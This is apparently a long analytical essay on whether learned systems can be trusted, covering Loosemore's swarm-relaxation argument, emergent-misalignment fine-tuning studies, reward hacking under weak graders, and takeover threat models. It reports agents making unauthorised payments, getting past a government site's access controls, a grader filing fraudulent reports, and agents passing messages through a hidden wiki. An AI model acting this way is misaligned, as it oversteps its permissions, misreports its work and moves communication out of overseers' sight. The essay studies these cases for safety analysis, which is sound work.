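The rocket first flew on 16 November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. VanZwieten and colleagues report that the multiplier generally stayed within 10% of 1. It moved further in yaw between 110 and 130 seconds after liftoff, when the two boosters were burning out unevenly, but stayed well within the predicted range. It was more active in roll than in the simulations, probably because of friction in the bearings that let the engines swivel. The models had left out this friction, but it did no harm.

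NASA launched four astronauts on Artemis II on 1 April 2026. In an early assessment, NASA found that the rocket had met its objectives and put the Orion spacecraft where it needed to be. We cannot tell from the launch's accuracy alone how much the adaptive part of the controller contributed, or whether it had anything to correct. On Artemis I, the ordinary controller would probably have been enough without adaptation, so the evidence that adaptation could save a failing rocket still comes from simulations and F/A-18 flight tests.

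## Loosemore's argument that self-organising minds would be safer

NASA made the SLS controller acceptable by letting it change one number within fixed limits. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Richard Loosemore, then at Wells College, proposes almost the opposite for artificial minds. He argues that a mind would be safer if its motives came from a very large number of weak influences, none of which could be identified as its goal.

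The paper answers warnings about artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that could learn new concepts and act sensibly in the world about as well as people do. In one warning, a machine told to make people happy puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. In another, a machine that has learned to value smiles covers the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Loosemore thinks people find these stories plausible because they assume every intelligent machine will have the same kind of design.

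### Two kinds of mind

Loosemore calls the assumed design "Canonical Logical AI". It stores knowledge as statements, in which each term stands for something in the world, and derives new statements by logic. Its goals are also statements. The machine breaks them into subgoals, scores each possible state of the world, and acts to maximise the expected score. Loosemore adds the condition that the parts may not interact in ways that make their combinations unpredictable.

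The alternative, "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence", drops that condition, so its elements need not stand for anything in particular. A group's behaviour depends on how its elements interact. The elements keep adjusting themselves to satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, meaning constraints that the system can violate with only a small penalty. Both the system's thinking and its motives work this way.

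A toy example shows how the adjustment, called relaxation, works. Suppose a program is looking at a dog in poor light and must judge, yes or no, whether the animal has fur, barks, wags its tail, wears a collar and is a dog. These usually go together, so a link between each pair of judgements pushes both towards the same answer with a strength of 1. The program takes each judgement in turn and adds up the pushes from the other four, counting +1 for a yes and −1 for a no. It sets the judgement to yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative, and leaves it unchanged if the total is zero. It repeats this process until a full round changes nothing.

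All five answers should be yes. The table shows what happens when the program starts with some of them wrong:

| Starting error | Push | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong | +4 on the wrong one | All five become right |
| One wrong, and stuck there | +2 on each of the others | The other four stay right |
| One wrong and stuck, with links of strength 10 | −7 on each of the others | All five become wrong |
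| Three wrong | −2 on each of the two right ones | All five become wrong |

One bad judgement cannot spoil the rest while its links to them are weak, even if it never changes, but when the links are strong it makes the others wrong too. Loosemore believes that explicit goals do the same to a logical machine. The last row is less encouraging for his argument, because it shows that relaxation can make the judgements agree on the wrong answer.

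### The argument about motives

Loosemore's case for the second design has three steps:

1. Bizarre failures happen when one explicit goal overrides everything else the machine knows.
2. If a machine's motives consist of a great many weak constraints, no single constraint can override the others.
3. A mind built this way therefore has no single point of failure in its motives.

The dopamine plan might satisfy a constraint about pleasure, but it would violate others about consent, fear and freedom, so the machine would drop it. In an online discussion of the argument, Loosemore gave the example of psychological manipulation. Nobody would need to tell the machine that this is a way of forcing people, because its concept of manipulation would include deliberate deception, which is linked to harm, and harm is linked to unfriendliness.

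For evidence, Loosemore cites 1986 work by the psychologists James McClelland and David Rumelhart and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who argued that weak constraints describe human thinking best. Loosemore says such constraints also produce a flexible intelligence that is "insensitive to noise". He adds that nobody has built a logical machine with human-level general intelligence, while about seven billion people already think by relaxation.

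As evidence, seven billion people are closer to one example than to seven billion, because they share a brain plan and an evolutionary history. Some people do sacrifice everything to a single aim, and none has had the powers that the warnings attribute to machines. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, Loosemore predicted that swarm relaxation systems would be "inherently stable", but admitted that nobody had yet built a complete AGI of this type.

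The longer version also treats logical systems and swarm relaxation systems as ends of a continuum. Programmers who build logical systems add sanity checks, which compare a conclusion with other things the system knows. As they add more, the checks account for more of the system's reasoning, until in a swarm relaxation system they account for all of it. A designer could therefore move gradually towards Loosemore's design.

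### The argument about inconsistency

Loosemore devotes much of his paper to a different argument, which would matter even if nobody built a swarm relaxation system. A machine clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its reasoning can go wrong. But the machine in the warnings treats its conclusions as beyond question, even when its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan is a mistake. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and argues that no coherent machine could combine it with knowledge of its own fallibility. He expects a logical machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself as a swarm relaxation system.

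A commenter on Loosemore's essay saw no contradiction. In the commenter's example, programmers try to define benevolence but produce a faulty definition, B001. A machine built to maximise B001 may understand that people meant something else and still maximise B001. Loosemore answered that this merely restated the story he had already refuted. But the commenter's machine has the wrong goal; it makes no error about the facts and need not think itself infallible.

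Even if Loosemore were right about the contradiction, that would show only that logical machines are less dangerous than people fear. The case for the safety of swarm relaxation depends on the argument about motives.

### The smiley-face objection

The smiley faces come from a dispute over a proposal that Bill Hibbard made in 2001. Machines would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and designers would then build what they had learned into more capable machines as their values. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, objected that a network trained on pictures of smiles might also classify a tiny molecular smiley face as a smile. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory because the machine would be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from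 a human face. Loosemore considers that reply reasonable.

Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, answers that the machine could easily tell the two apart, and that the difficulty is getting it to classify them as people want. Suppose a picture has only three features, each present or absent, which gives eight possible combinations: the mouth curves upwards, the face is life-sized, and the face belongs to a living person. If the training pictures all show living, life-sized people, some smiling and some not, they determine how to classify only two of the eight combinations. The other six can each be classified either way, so 2^6, or 64, rules fit every training picture. Half of these rules classify a tiny, lifeless, upturned mouth as a smile.

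A learning method does not choose among such rules at random, and may well prefer a sensible one. But the pictures cannot guarantee this, because all 64 rules fit them equally well. Yudkowsky retells a possibly untrue story about a network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It got all 100 of its training photographs right, and another 100 that the researchers had held back. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

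This objection affects Loosemore's design as well as the logical one, because Yudkowsky's classifier is a neural network and contains no written definition of a smile. Loosemore can still object that Yudkowsky attaches the classifier to a machine that maximises one learned quantity. In the online discussion he rejected a similar rule, "choose a plan that people would say they understand", as a strong constraint. He argued that a concept made of many weak constraints should have no hidden exceptions, because any small group of those constraints has almost no influence, like a few molecules in a gas. He also expected different minds of this type to form much the same concepts. As a further precaution, designers would raise the machine from a childlike state and watch for deviations.

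Watching a machine develop may not help much in judging whether it is safe. Yudkowsky points out that a machine whose goal is smiles can get them only by pleasing people while it is weak, so it would behave well throughout that period.

### Shared errors and missing proof

The comparison with a gas also depends on the molecules moving more or less independently. Suppose a machine judges a plan by adding up 10,000 weak constraints, each of which is off by 0.01. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, most of them cancel, and the total is typically off by about 0.01 × √10,000, or 1. If they are all in the same direction, the total is off by 100. Adding constraints makes independent errors smaller in proportion to the total, but not a shared error, just as adding a third identical pump did little to make the cooling system more reliable when the pumps shared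 a cause of failure.

A participant in the online discussion raised this doubt, and Loosemore replied that the constraints in such systems are small and extremely independent, but he did not explain why they would be. Constraints learned from the same experience could easily have the same gap. If none of that experience involves a machine able to alter people's brains, what the machine has learned about happiness, consent and honesty may all go wrong together when it gains that ability.

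Another commenter agreed that many weak constraints should be more robust than a few hard ones, but said that building a machine that fails gracefully in every unusual case is a separate problem from knowing that one has done so. Builders who couldn't tell could trust a dangerous machine or reject a safe one, and the commenter thought both mistakes would be terrible.

Loosemore largely concedes the second problem. He accepts that nobody can give a mathematical guarantee for a system of weak constraints, but thinks it might still be far more reliable than systems with such a guarantee. He may be right, but a buyer would have no way to tell whether a particular system was reliable, just as the plant owner could not tell an excellent shutdown system from a poor one.

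### Today's networks as a partial test

Large language models are much closer to Loosemore's second type than to his first. Their knowledge is stored in billions of weights, few of which mean anything alone, and they contain no written list of goals with a score for every state of the world.

They differ somewhat from the design he had in mind, however. Most compute each piece of text in a single pass instead of settling on it through repeated adjustment. Companies also train them partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and Loosemore had no faith in that method. He could fairly say that nobody has tested his design. But his argument depends on spreading motives over many weak influences, so it should apply at least roughly to any network that does this.

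One of Loosemore's expectations has held up fairly well. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* observes that current models first learn from vast amounts of human writing, which plausibly gives them human-like concepts of helpfulness and honesty early on. It adds that a model can understand these concepts without being motivated by them.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment in which they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (gave the finished model further training) only on examples of insecure computer code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour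 from a narrow task "emergent misalignment".

They usually measure it with eight open-ended questions from the original study. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, which here means harmlessness and good intentions. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

The training data need not be harmful to produce misaligned answers. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data expressing aesthetic or scatological preferences and collected 150 answers to each of the eight questions. By this test, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned after training on the aesthetic data, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on the scatological data. Another team had found a rate of 4.0% among coherent answers after training on malicious code.

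Domingues and colleagues ran a larger comparison, fine-tuning eight openly available models on each of 13 datasets. They tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out items on the subject of the fine-tuning. Their score divides how much a model worsened by how much it could have worsened. A model that deceived people 20% of the time before fine-tuning and 60% after worsened by 40 percentage points out of a possible 80, so it would score 0.5.

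| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers. The scores stayed near zero, so the bad answers caused the change, not fine-tuning alone.

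The results at either end of the table are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of ability, which may account for part of its score. The last model may only appear resistant, because the fine-tuning method changed the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

The effect depends heavily on details. Averaged over these eight models, insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, although the score for discrimination rose to 0.18. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls emergent misalignment more brittle than earlier work implied. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that effect came from a difference in the length of the answers. When the researchers removed this difference,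 they could make the models misaligned and then aligned again repeatedly.

### Effects on each premise

Loosemore's first premise, that bizarre failures come from one explicit goal, is too narrow. Nobody gave GPT-4o a goal of eradicating humanity, or any other statement to interpret too literally. The failures differ from those in the warnings, since the fine-tuned models gave bad advice and did not pursue one aim at any cost. A defender of Loosemore could say that relaxation prevents the pursuit of one aim at any cost, and these experiments would not refute that. But Loosemore expected his design to be safe because its motives take so much context into account, and in these experiments training on one narrow task changed behaviour in many others.

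There is also evidence that the damage has limits. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used 822 prompts that people had typed to chatbots and that a model could answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning a model, they measured how close each prompt was to the training data in the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts tended to get the most harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean harm always fell as distance grew, compared with only −0.07 for models without the fine-tuning. An overriding goal of the kind Loosemore fears would presumably affect distant subjects as much as near ones, so this pattern mildly supports him.

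The second premise, that no weak constraint can override the rest, holds within its limited scope. Engineers often round a trained network's weights to fewer digits, or delete many of the smallest, and usually lose little accuracy. This is roughly what one would expect if small, unrelated errors cancel, and it supports the old claim that such networks tolerate noise and damage.

Like robot swarms, language models tolerate some kinds of fault better than others. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens (fragments of text) to the end of each of the original eight questions. They tried 200 additions and averaged 30 answers for each version. In four fine-tuned models, the average harm score for a question varied by between 52 and 74 points out of 100, depending on which tokens were added. These models had already learned to misbehave, so an ordinary model's scores may vary much less.

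The third step of the argument, from weak constraints to no single point of failure, overlooks how fine-tuning differs from random damage. Fine-tuning changes many weights together to reduce the same error, and these thousands of weak influences can evidently act as one strong one. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice and found one direction in its internal activity, a pattern in which many units vary together, that was associated with misaligned answers. Removing it cut the share of such answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. According to Domingues and colleagues, other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with the smallest type of add-on in common use, which shifts the weights it modifies along a single direction.

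No single direction controls misalignment in every model, though. When Li and colleagues removed from the medical model a direction they had found in a copy trained on insecure code, the medical model's rate of misaligned answers rose to 15.3%.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) proposes that narrow training erodes a model's earlier alignment. If so, that would weaken Loosemore's argument, because good behaviour held in place by thousands of constraints should not erode so easily. He could reply that developers add most of a current model's good behaviour late in training, as a thin layer, whereas his machine would acquire its motives and concepts together from the start. Researchers could test this reply by training two otherwise similar networks, one with good behaviour added late and one that learns motives and concepts together, and then fine-tuning both on the same insecure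 code.

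## Which reasons for distrust apply to systems that learn

The fine-tuning experiments are a reason for caution about large language models, but not obviously about a camera that sorts ripe tomatoes from green ones. Both are learned systems. They differ in what happens after engineers approve them, how much damage a mistake can do, and what else they affect. Instead of asking whether learned systems deserve trust, an engineer can ask five questions about a particular one:

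1. Does its behaviour change after approval?
2. Can engineers explain its behaviour from its internals?
3. Do copies of it share faults?
4. Do its failures stay local, and can people undo them?
5. Does it interact with other systems that adapt?

### Change after approval

Approval tests show what a system was like when it was tested. The results still apply a year later if its weights have stayed fixed, but if it has kept learning, they describe an earlier version of the system. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, imagines a machine that learns continually, as people do, so that even reading the morning newspaper would open every earlier experiment on it to question.

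A language model's weights usually stay the same while people use it, but its behaviour can still change. Many models now work as agents that take actions such as running programs, and some keep notes from one task to the next. Suppose an agent writes in a note in March that a manager didn't mind when it bought software without asking. In April it reads the note and makes a much larger purchase without asking. Engineers who tested the agent in January, when it had no notes, could not have seen this behaviour.

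Engineers can list everything that may change in a learning system, including the weights, the memory, the agent's tools and the version of the model that the supplier provides. They can also keep a copy of the approved system and give it the same tests as a system that has been in use for six months, which is impossible with a human pilot.

A system that stays the same can still become unsafe when its surroundings change. The Patriot's clock worked the same way in Saudi Arabia as in Europe, but crews there ran it for much longer. Old tests still describe an unchanged system, but they may not cover the job it is now doing.

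### Explanations from a system's internals

A good explanation of a system's behaviour lets engineers predict what it will do in cases they have not tested. Byrnes compares an aircraft that pitches left in unusually thin air with a language model that answers "apple" when one might expect "banana". The aircraft's designers could probably find a satisfying reason fairly quickly, but explaining the model's answer might take decades.

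Engineers can read every weight in a network and adjust all of them to reduce a chosen error, which nobody can do with even a mouse's brain. The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose therefore call networks "white boxes". Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares replies, in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, that having the weights is very different from understanding them, and that research on understanding them is slow. Byrnes would rather drop the term, since both sides can agree that engineers can read all the weights but explain little of what they read.

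In 2026 experiments by Li and colleagues, removing one internal direction made a model less harmful, but removing a direction from a differently trained copy made that copy worse. Researchers can therefore find internal patterns that affect a model's behaviour, and sometimes use them to improve it, without having an explanation that also holds for other versions of the model.

Networks also often learn the same function more than once, as the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt points out. Suppose two groups of units can each recognise a stop sign on their own. An analyst who switches off only one group at a time sees no change in either case, and might conclude that neither group matters, but the network would miss the sign if both were off. A table of single failures has the same weakness when two amplifiers work in parallel.

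Engineers can be more confident in an explanation if they use it to correctly predict a test's result before running the test. They might predict which new images a classifier will get wrong, and how its answers will change if they alter a particular group of units. An explanation that fits only the cases they have already seen could fit them by coincidence.

Many language models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can help investigators. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that found a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it. The model wrote about whether it had permission, then treated the money as effectively abandoned and made an unauthorised payment. The text suggests a reason for the payment, but it is model output, like an answer, and may not match the calculations that led to the payment.

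### Faults shared by copies

Companies can copy a trained network perfectly, including its mistakes. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of images. If five such classifiers made mistakes independently, their majority vote would be wrong only about 0.9% of the time. Five copies of one classifier all give the same answer for each image, so their vote would still be wrong 10% of the time.

Training the five classifiers separately may not help enough, because they could learn the same mistake from the same pictures. Engineers can check by counting how often two of them fail on the same image. If each gets 100 of 1,000 test images wrong and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 10. If both are wrong on 60, a fault tree that multiplied their failure rates would underestimate the rate at which both fail by a factor of six.

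Copies that work in different places usually encounter different conditions, so a shared fault may cause scattered accidents over several months. A shared trigger can make the accidents happen at about the same time. If a country introduces a new road sign that one classifier misreads, every car with that classifier could misread it in the same week. But the manufacturer could send one correction to all the cars, whereas human drivers would each have to learn it separately. The correction would need careful testing, because a mistake in it would also reach every car.

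Steinhardt recommends using a variety of models, because if one develops a dangerous goal, others without that goal may be able to stop it. Steinhardt also acknowledges that competition between models with different goals could make the whole population behave worse. Variety protects against shared faults, but it may make the interactions between models harder to predict.

### Failures that people can contain and undo

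A photo program that sometimes labels a dog as a cat does little harm, and its owner can correct the label. A car's braking system that made mistakes as often could kill someone. The reasons to distrust a system that learns therefore depend on its job as well as its design.

People can also lose the ability to correct a system. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, recalls the Viking 1 lander, which had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its engineers had designed it so that they could fix such problems by sending new software from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update for the battery, which accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then no longer receive updates, including one that would have repaired the mistake. The ARPANET engineers had a milder version of this problem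 in 1980, when they could reach the broken network's routers only through the network itself.

Even when a correction is possible, somebody has to notice the failure in time. OpenAI has published 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised or unwanted actions, on a page it set up after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Forlini, most of the 19 date from May or June, and months passed before OpenAI found them or made them public. The wallet payment was made on 26 June, and OpenAI found it in September, at least nine weeks later. In another case, an agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI can retrain the agent, but deleting a file does not prove that no other copy exists, which may not matter much for bed statistics but would matter a great deal for patients'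 records.

The best evidence about recovery comes from rehearsing it. Engineers can cause a harmless failure on purpose, measure how long people take to notice and repair it, and check that the repair does not depend on the part that failed. They can then compare that time with how long a real failure would take to do lasting damage.

Discovery of unanticipated failures may get faster. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find misbehaviour from the way users respond. This should work well when an agent annoys its user, but it seems less likely to catch an agent that pleases its user by harming somebody else.

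Published cases do not show how often agents fail, because the total number of tasks is unknown. Which cases are available also depends on who publishes. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the AI evaluation group METR, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post, so the counts cannot be used to compare how often the two companies' agents misbehave. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep certain information for investigators and include enough detail in their reports, which would at least make individual cases easier to understand.

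### Interaction with other adapting systems

Two systems that adapt to each other can change in ways that neither would alone. AI companies often use one model to grade another's work during training. If the grader misses cheating, it rewards it, and the model being trained becomes more likely to cheat again. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks this may have contributed to the Hugging Face incident.

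A grader can catch half of all cheating and still encourage it. Suppose an honest attempt at a task earns a reward 40% of the time, while cheating always earns one unless the grader notices. In each round, training multiplies the ratio of cheating to honest attempts by the ratio of their average rewards. If 1% of attempts are dishonest at the start:

| Share of cheating that the grader catches | Change in the ratio each round | Result |
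|---|---|---|
| 30% | × 1.75 | Most attempts are dishonest after 9 rounds |
| 50% | × 1.25 | Most attempts are dishonest after 21 rounds |
| 60% | × 1 | The share stays at 1% |
| 70% | × 0.75 | Cheating dies out |

Real training is more complicated, but the example shows why engineers judging a grader need to know how often honest attempts succeed as well as how accurate the grader is. If honest attempts succeeded only 10% of the time, the grader would have to catch more than 90% of the cheating.

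OpenAI's cases include failures by graders. One grader marked some responses from the agent that downloaded the hospital data as wrong and others as correct. In a case from 6 October 2026, a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own findings. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, extended its monitoring to all such training and evaluation, and stopped models from reaching the live internet during either.

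Agents may also affect one another through connections that nobody planned. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using a nearly abandoned German programming wiki as a private message board. A message on such a board can influence any agent that later reads it, even if engineers have fixed that agent's weights and given it no memory. In Perrow's grid, this would count as interactive complexity. Testing agents one at a time would probably miss it.

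Aircraft have a longer record of automated systems interfering with one another. In the 18 aviation incidents and accidents that Woods discusses, some systems hid the misbehaviour of others. Some also compensated for another system's fault until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was harder for the crew to recover from. For instance, an autopilot might hold the wings level against a growing imbalance, then disconnect at its limit and leave the pilots to deal with the whole imbalance at once.

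Woods recommends testing how well people and machines coordinate when something disrupts their joint work. For a group of AI agents, engineers could change one agent's instructions halfway through a task or cut off a channel between two of them, and see how the others respond. The engineers would also need records of everything each agent read and wrote, including on websites outside the company.

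### Four systems compared

The table gives likely answers for four kinds of system, but a different job or different permissions can change those answers.

| Question | Fixed image classifier | Language-model agent with memory | Controller that learns in use | Population of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does its behaviour change after approval? | No, though its inputs may | Yes: its memory changes even if its weights do not | Yes, by design | Yes: agents join, leave and influence one another |
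| Can engineers explain its behaviour from its internals? | Partly | In fragments | Often, if it adjusts only a few numbers and the model of the machine is right | Not from any one agent |
| Do copies share faults? | Yes, all of them | Yes at first; less as their memories diverge | They share faults in the learning rule, but may have different settings | Yes, if they use the same model |
| Are failures local and reversible? | Yes for sorting photos; no for braking a car | Depends on what the agent may do without permission | Often not, as in an aircraft | Less often, because failures can spread |
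| Does it interact with other adapting systems? | Usually not | Yes, with users and often with other agents | Sometimes, if another controller acts on the same machine | Yes |

How much the other answers matter depends on the harm a failure could do, so the answers cannot be added up into a score. If failures do little damage and are easy to undo, a company may reasonably use a system it cannot explain and learn from the failures. If one failure could kill hundreds of people, engineers need good answers to all the other questions before anyone switches the system on.

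The comparison also shows that the reasons for distrust differ between systems. The main worry with the classifier is that every copy will make the same mistake. The controller may be much easier to understand, but it can drift out of adjustment during quiet periods, as in bursting. An agent with memory can have both problems, because all its copies start with the same faults and each then changes in its own way.

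### Neural networks as complex adaptive systems

Steinhardt argues that engineers should distrust their usual methods when working with any neural network. He describes networks as complex adaptive systems, in which many parts adapt to their surroundings and to one another. Ecosystems and financial markets are other examples. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, similarly says that methods that examine each component in isolation fail on such systems.

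Attempts to control these systems often have unintended effects. A city builds a road to relieve congestion, the road attracts more drivers, and the traffic gets worse. Steinhardt thinks that three standard engineering methods help less than usual in such cases:

- **Reliability.** A government can test a campaign on many audiences and still provoke a counterculture, because people react to the campaign.
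- **Modularity.** The parts of a system adapt to one another, so the boundaries between them weaken. The branches of the US government have found ways to use power beyond their original limits.
- **Redundancy.** Spare routes keep a system running, but they also make it harder to change. If a city closes one street, its traffic moves to the next.

Steinhardt also worries that goals could emerge that no designer chose. An ant colony finds food and defends its nest even though each ant follows simple rules, and organisations often try to survive and grow whatever their official purpose.

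He therefore suggests avoiding rewards that lead a system gradually towards bad behaviour. If developers start with poor graders and slowly improve them, a model may learn to fool them early and keep fooling them as they improve. Starting with good graders would be safer, because a model would have to change its behaviour a great deal before cheating increased its reward. In the grading example above, this means starting in the bottom row of the table. If developers improved the grader only after twenty rounds at 50%, the model would already be cheating in almost half its attempts.

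Steinhardt's argument may be partly circular. If people call a system complex because they find it hard to understand, they learn little from hearing that complex systems are hard to control. Perrow had a similar difficulty with coupling. Another objection is that most of Steinhardt's examples stop after one attempt. A city that sees traffic increase can learn from the feedback that upset its first plan, try a congestion charge, measure the result and adjust the price.

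His example of government is weak for a different reason. The separation of powers has not prevented every abuse, but it may have prevented many, and the right comparison is with a government without it. Engineers likewise have to ask whether dividing an AI system into parts makes it safer than leaving it whole.

A network's units are also much simpler than drivers, animals or voters, who adapt for their own reasons. Steinhardt accepts this difference but thinks groups of units could develop something like goals, much as a compulsion can persist in someone's brain against their wishes. He adds that a network is part of a larger system that includes its users and other models, all of which can adapt to it.

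The comparison fits training better than it fits a finished network with fixed weights. During training, the weights adjust to one another, and a change in the rewards can have surprising effects. Afterwards, engineers can give the network the same input a thousand times and it will not react like the drivers. A fixed classifier in a factory, for example, is complex but hardly adaptive. The comparison fits again when the network joins other agents or its users begin to change their behaviour.

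### Space probes, reactors and computer security

Yudkowsky and Soares take a much darker view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their subject is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and they argue that companies "grow" such systems by training without understanding what they have made. Adler's review of the book explains their comparison with spacecraft. Engineers can only approximate the conditions a lander will meet until it enters the Martian atmosphere, and they may not get another chance.

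With the details from Yudkowsky's later essay, the argument has four steps:

1. A sufficiently powerful AI could prevent people from correcting it or from building a replacement.
2. The first such AI therefore has to be safe, because nobody could learn from its failure and try again.
3. Everything that engineers learn beforehand will come from weaker systems in different conditions.
4. Engineers understand trained networks much less well than they understand spacecraft and reactors, which have failed anyway.

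Yudkowsky's example for the third step is the Mars Observer, which NASA lost three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but it could not reproduce 11 months of weightlessness on the ground.

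He also cites the reactor design used at Chernobyl, which came with a written theory of why it would not explode. A commenter on *Irretrievability* says that at least two people had calculated, in classified reports, how it could explode under the conditions in which it did. Managers considered the fix too expensive and relied on a rule in the manual, although the control room did not display a value operators needed to follow it. If that account is right, Chernobyl is a better example of a known danger that people dismissed than of a failure nobody could foresee.

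Pope and Belrose think these analogies leave out the advantages of working with software. Engineers can inspect a network's weights, restore it to an earlier state and repeat an experiment exactly. They can try thousands of corrections on copies before changing the original. Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% in the essay that Byrnes answers. Byrnes is much more pessimistic, partly because he expects the most powerful future systems to learn continually. Engineers would then learn less about the system in use by resetting a copy. Belrose denies that the essay's argument depends on future AI resembling today's language models.

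Pope also objects to the comparison with rockets because randomly doubling a rocket's fuel tanks would make it explode, whereas making a network larger usually improves it. This difference is real, but it concerns changes that engineers choose because they expect them to help. The fine-tuning experiments showed that networks tolerate harmful training less well.

The comparison with computer security raises a separate issue, because security engineers assume that an intelligent opponent will search for any weakness. A defence that stops 99% of attacks may therefore soon stop almost none. Pope answers that training has no such opponent. If a method produces a safe model 99% of the time, the training process will not search for ways to make it fail more often. He accepts that a dangerous model could become an opponent later, and that some users already try to break a model's safeguards.

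Pope's answer is convincing about training but less so about agents carrying out tasks. The agent that downloaded the hospital data was blocked at first but kept trying until it found a way past the controls. It did not need to be hostile to do this. Engineers who design access controls for such agents should borrow from computer security, even if they reject the larger comparison.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. They have a stake in the dispute, because critics say work like theirs will destroy the world, but the complaint is partly fair. The story of the Mars Observer shows that careful people can fail at a new task, but not how likely they are to fail at a different one. Having only one attempt also does not guarantee failure. Yudkowsky uses France's defeat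 in 1940 to illustrate a disaster that allowed no second try, but a commenter points out that Germany also had only one attempt and succeeded.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much engineers can learn from weaker systems. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom another commenter quotes, expects them to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied this, and that the question is whether they will learn enough. Suppose a superintelligence would have ten independent problems, any of which would be fatal if engineers had not already found and fixed it:

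| Chance that a weaker system reveals each problem in time | Chance that engineers find all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

People who agree that experiments usually reveal problems could therefore still disagree greatly about the danger. The numbers are invented, and the problems might be fewer, less deadly or likely to appear together. But the example shows why engineers' ability to learn from experience does not settle the dispute.

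OpenAI's cases give some support to the optimists. Agents cheated, got round controls and produced false reports while people could still retrain them and restrict their access. Sam Marks, another critic quoted in the comments, had suggested that models might behave deceptively before they were good at it, which would give researchers a chance to respond. The pessimists can point out that months passed before OpenAI noticed. Researchers could test the disagreement each time a stronger model appears by recording which of its serious failures they had already seen in weaker models.

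## What testing can show about rare failures

Such a record would include only failures that happen often enough for somebody to see them. Testing can show only a limited amount about rarer failures, and this limit applies equally to a specified design, a robot swarm and a neural network.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. It falls to 5% when np is about 3. If a system completes n trials without failing, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 successful trials, for example, the bound is about 1 in 100.

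The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show it. A system that never fails and one that fails once in 10,000 trials would probably both complete 300 trials without failing. The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 7.8/n after three.

The same rule works for hours of running:

| Target failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit | Time for 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
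| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

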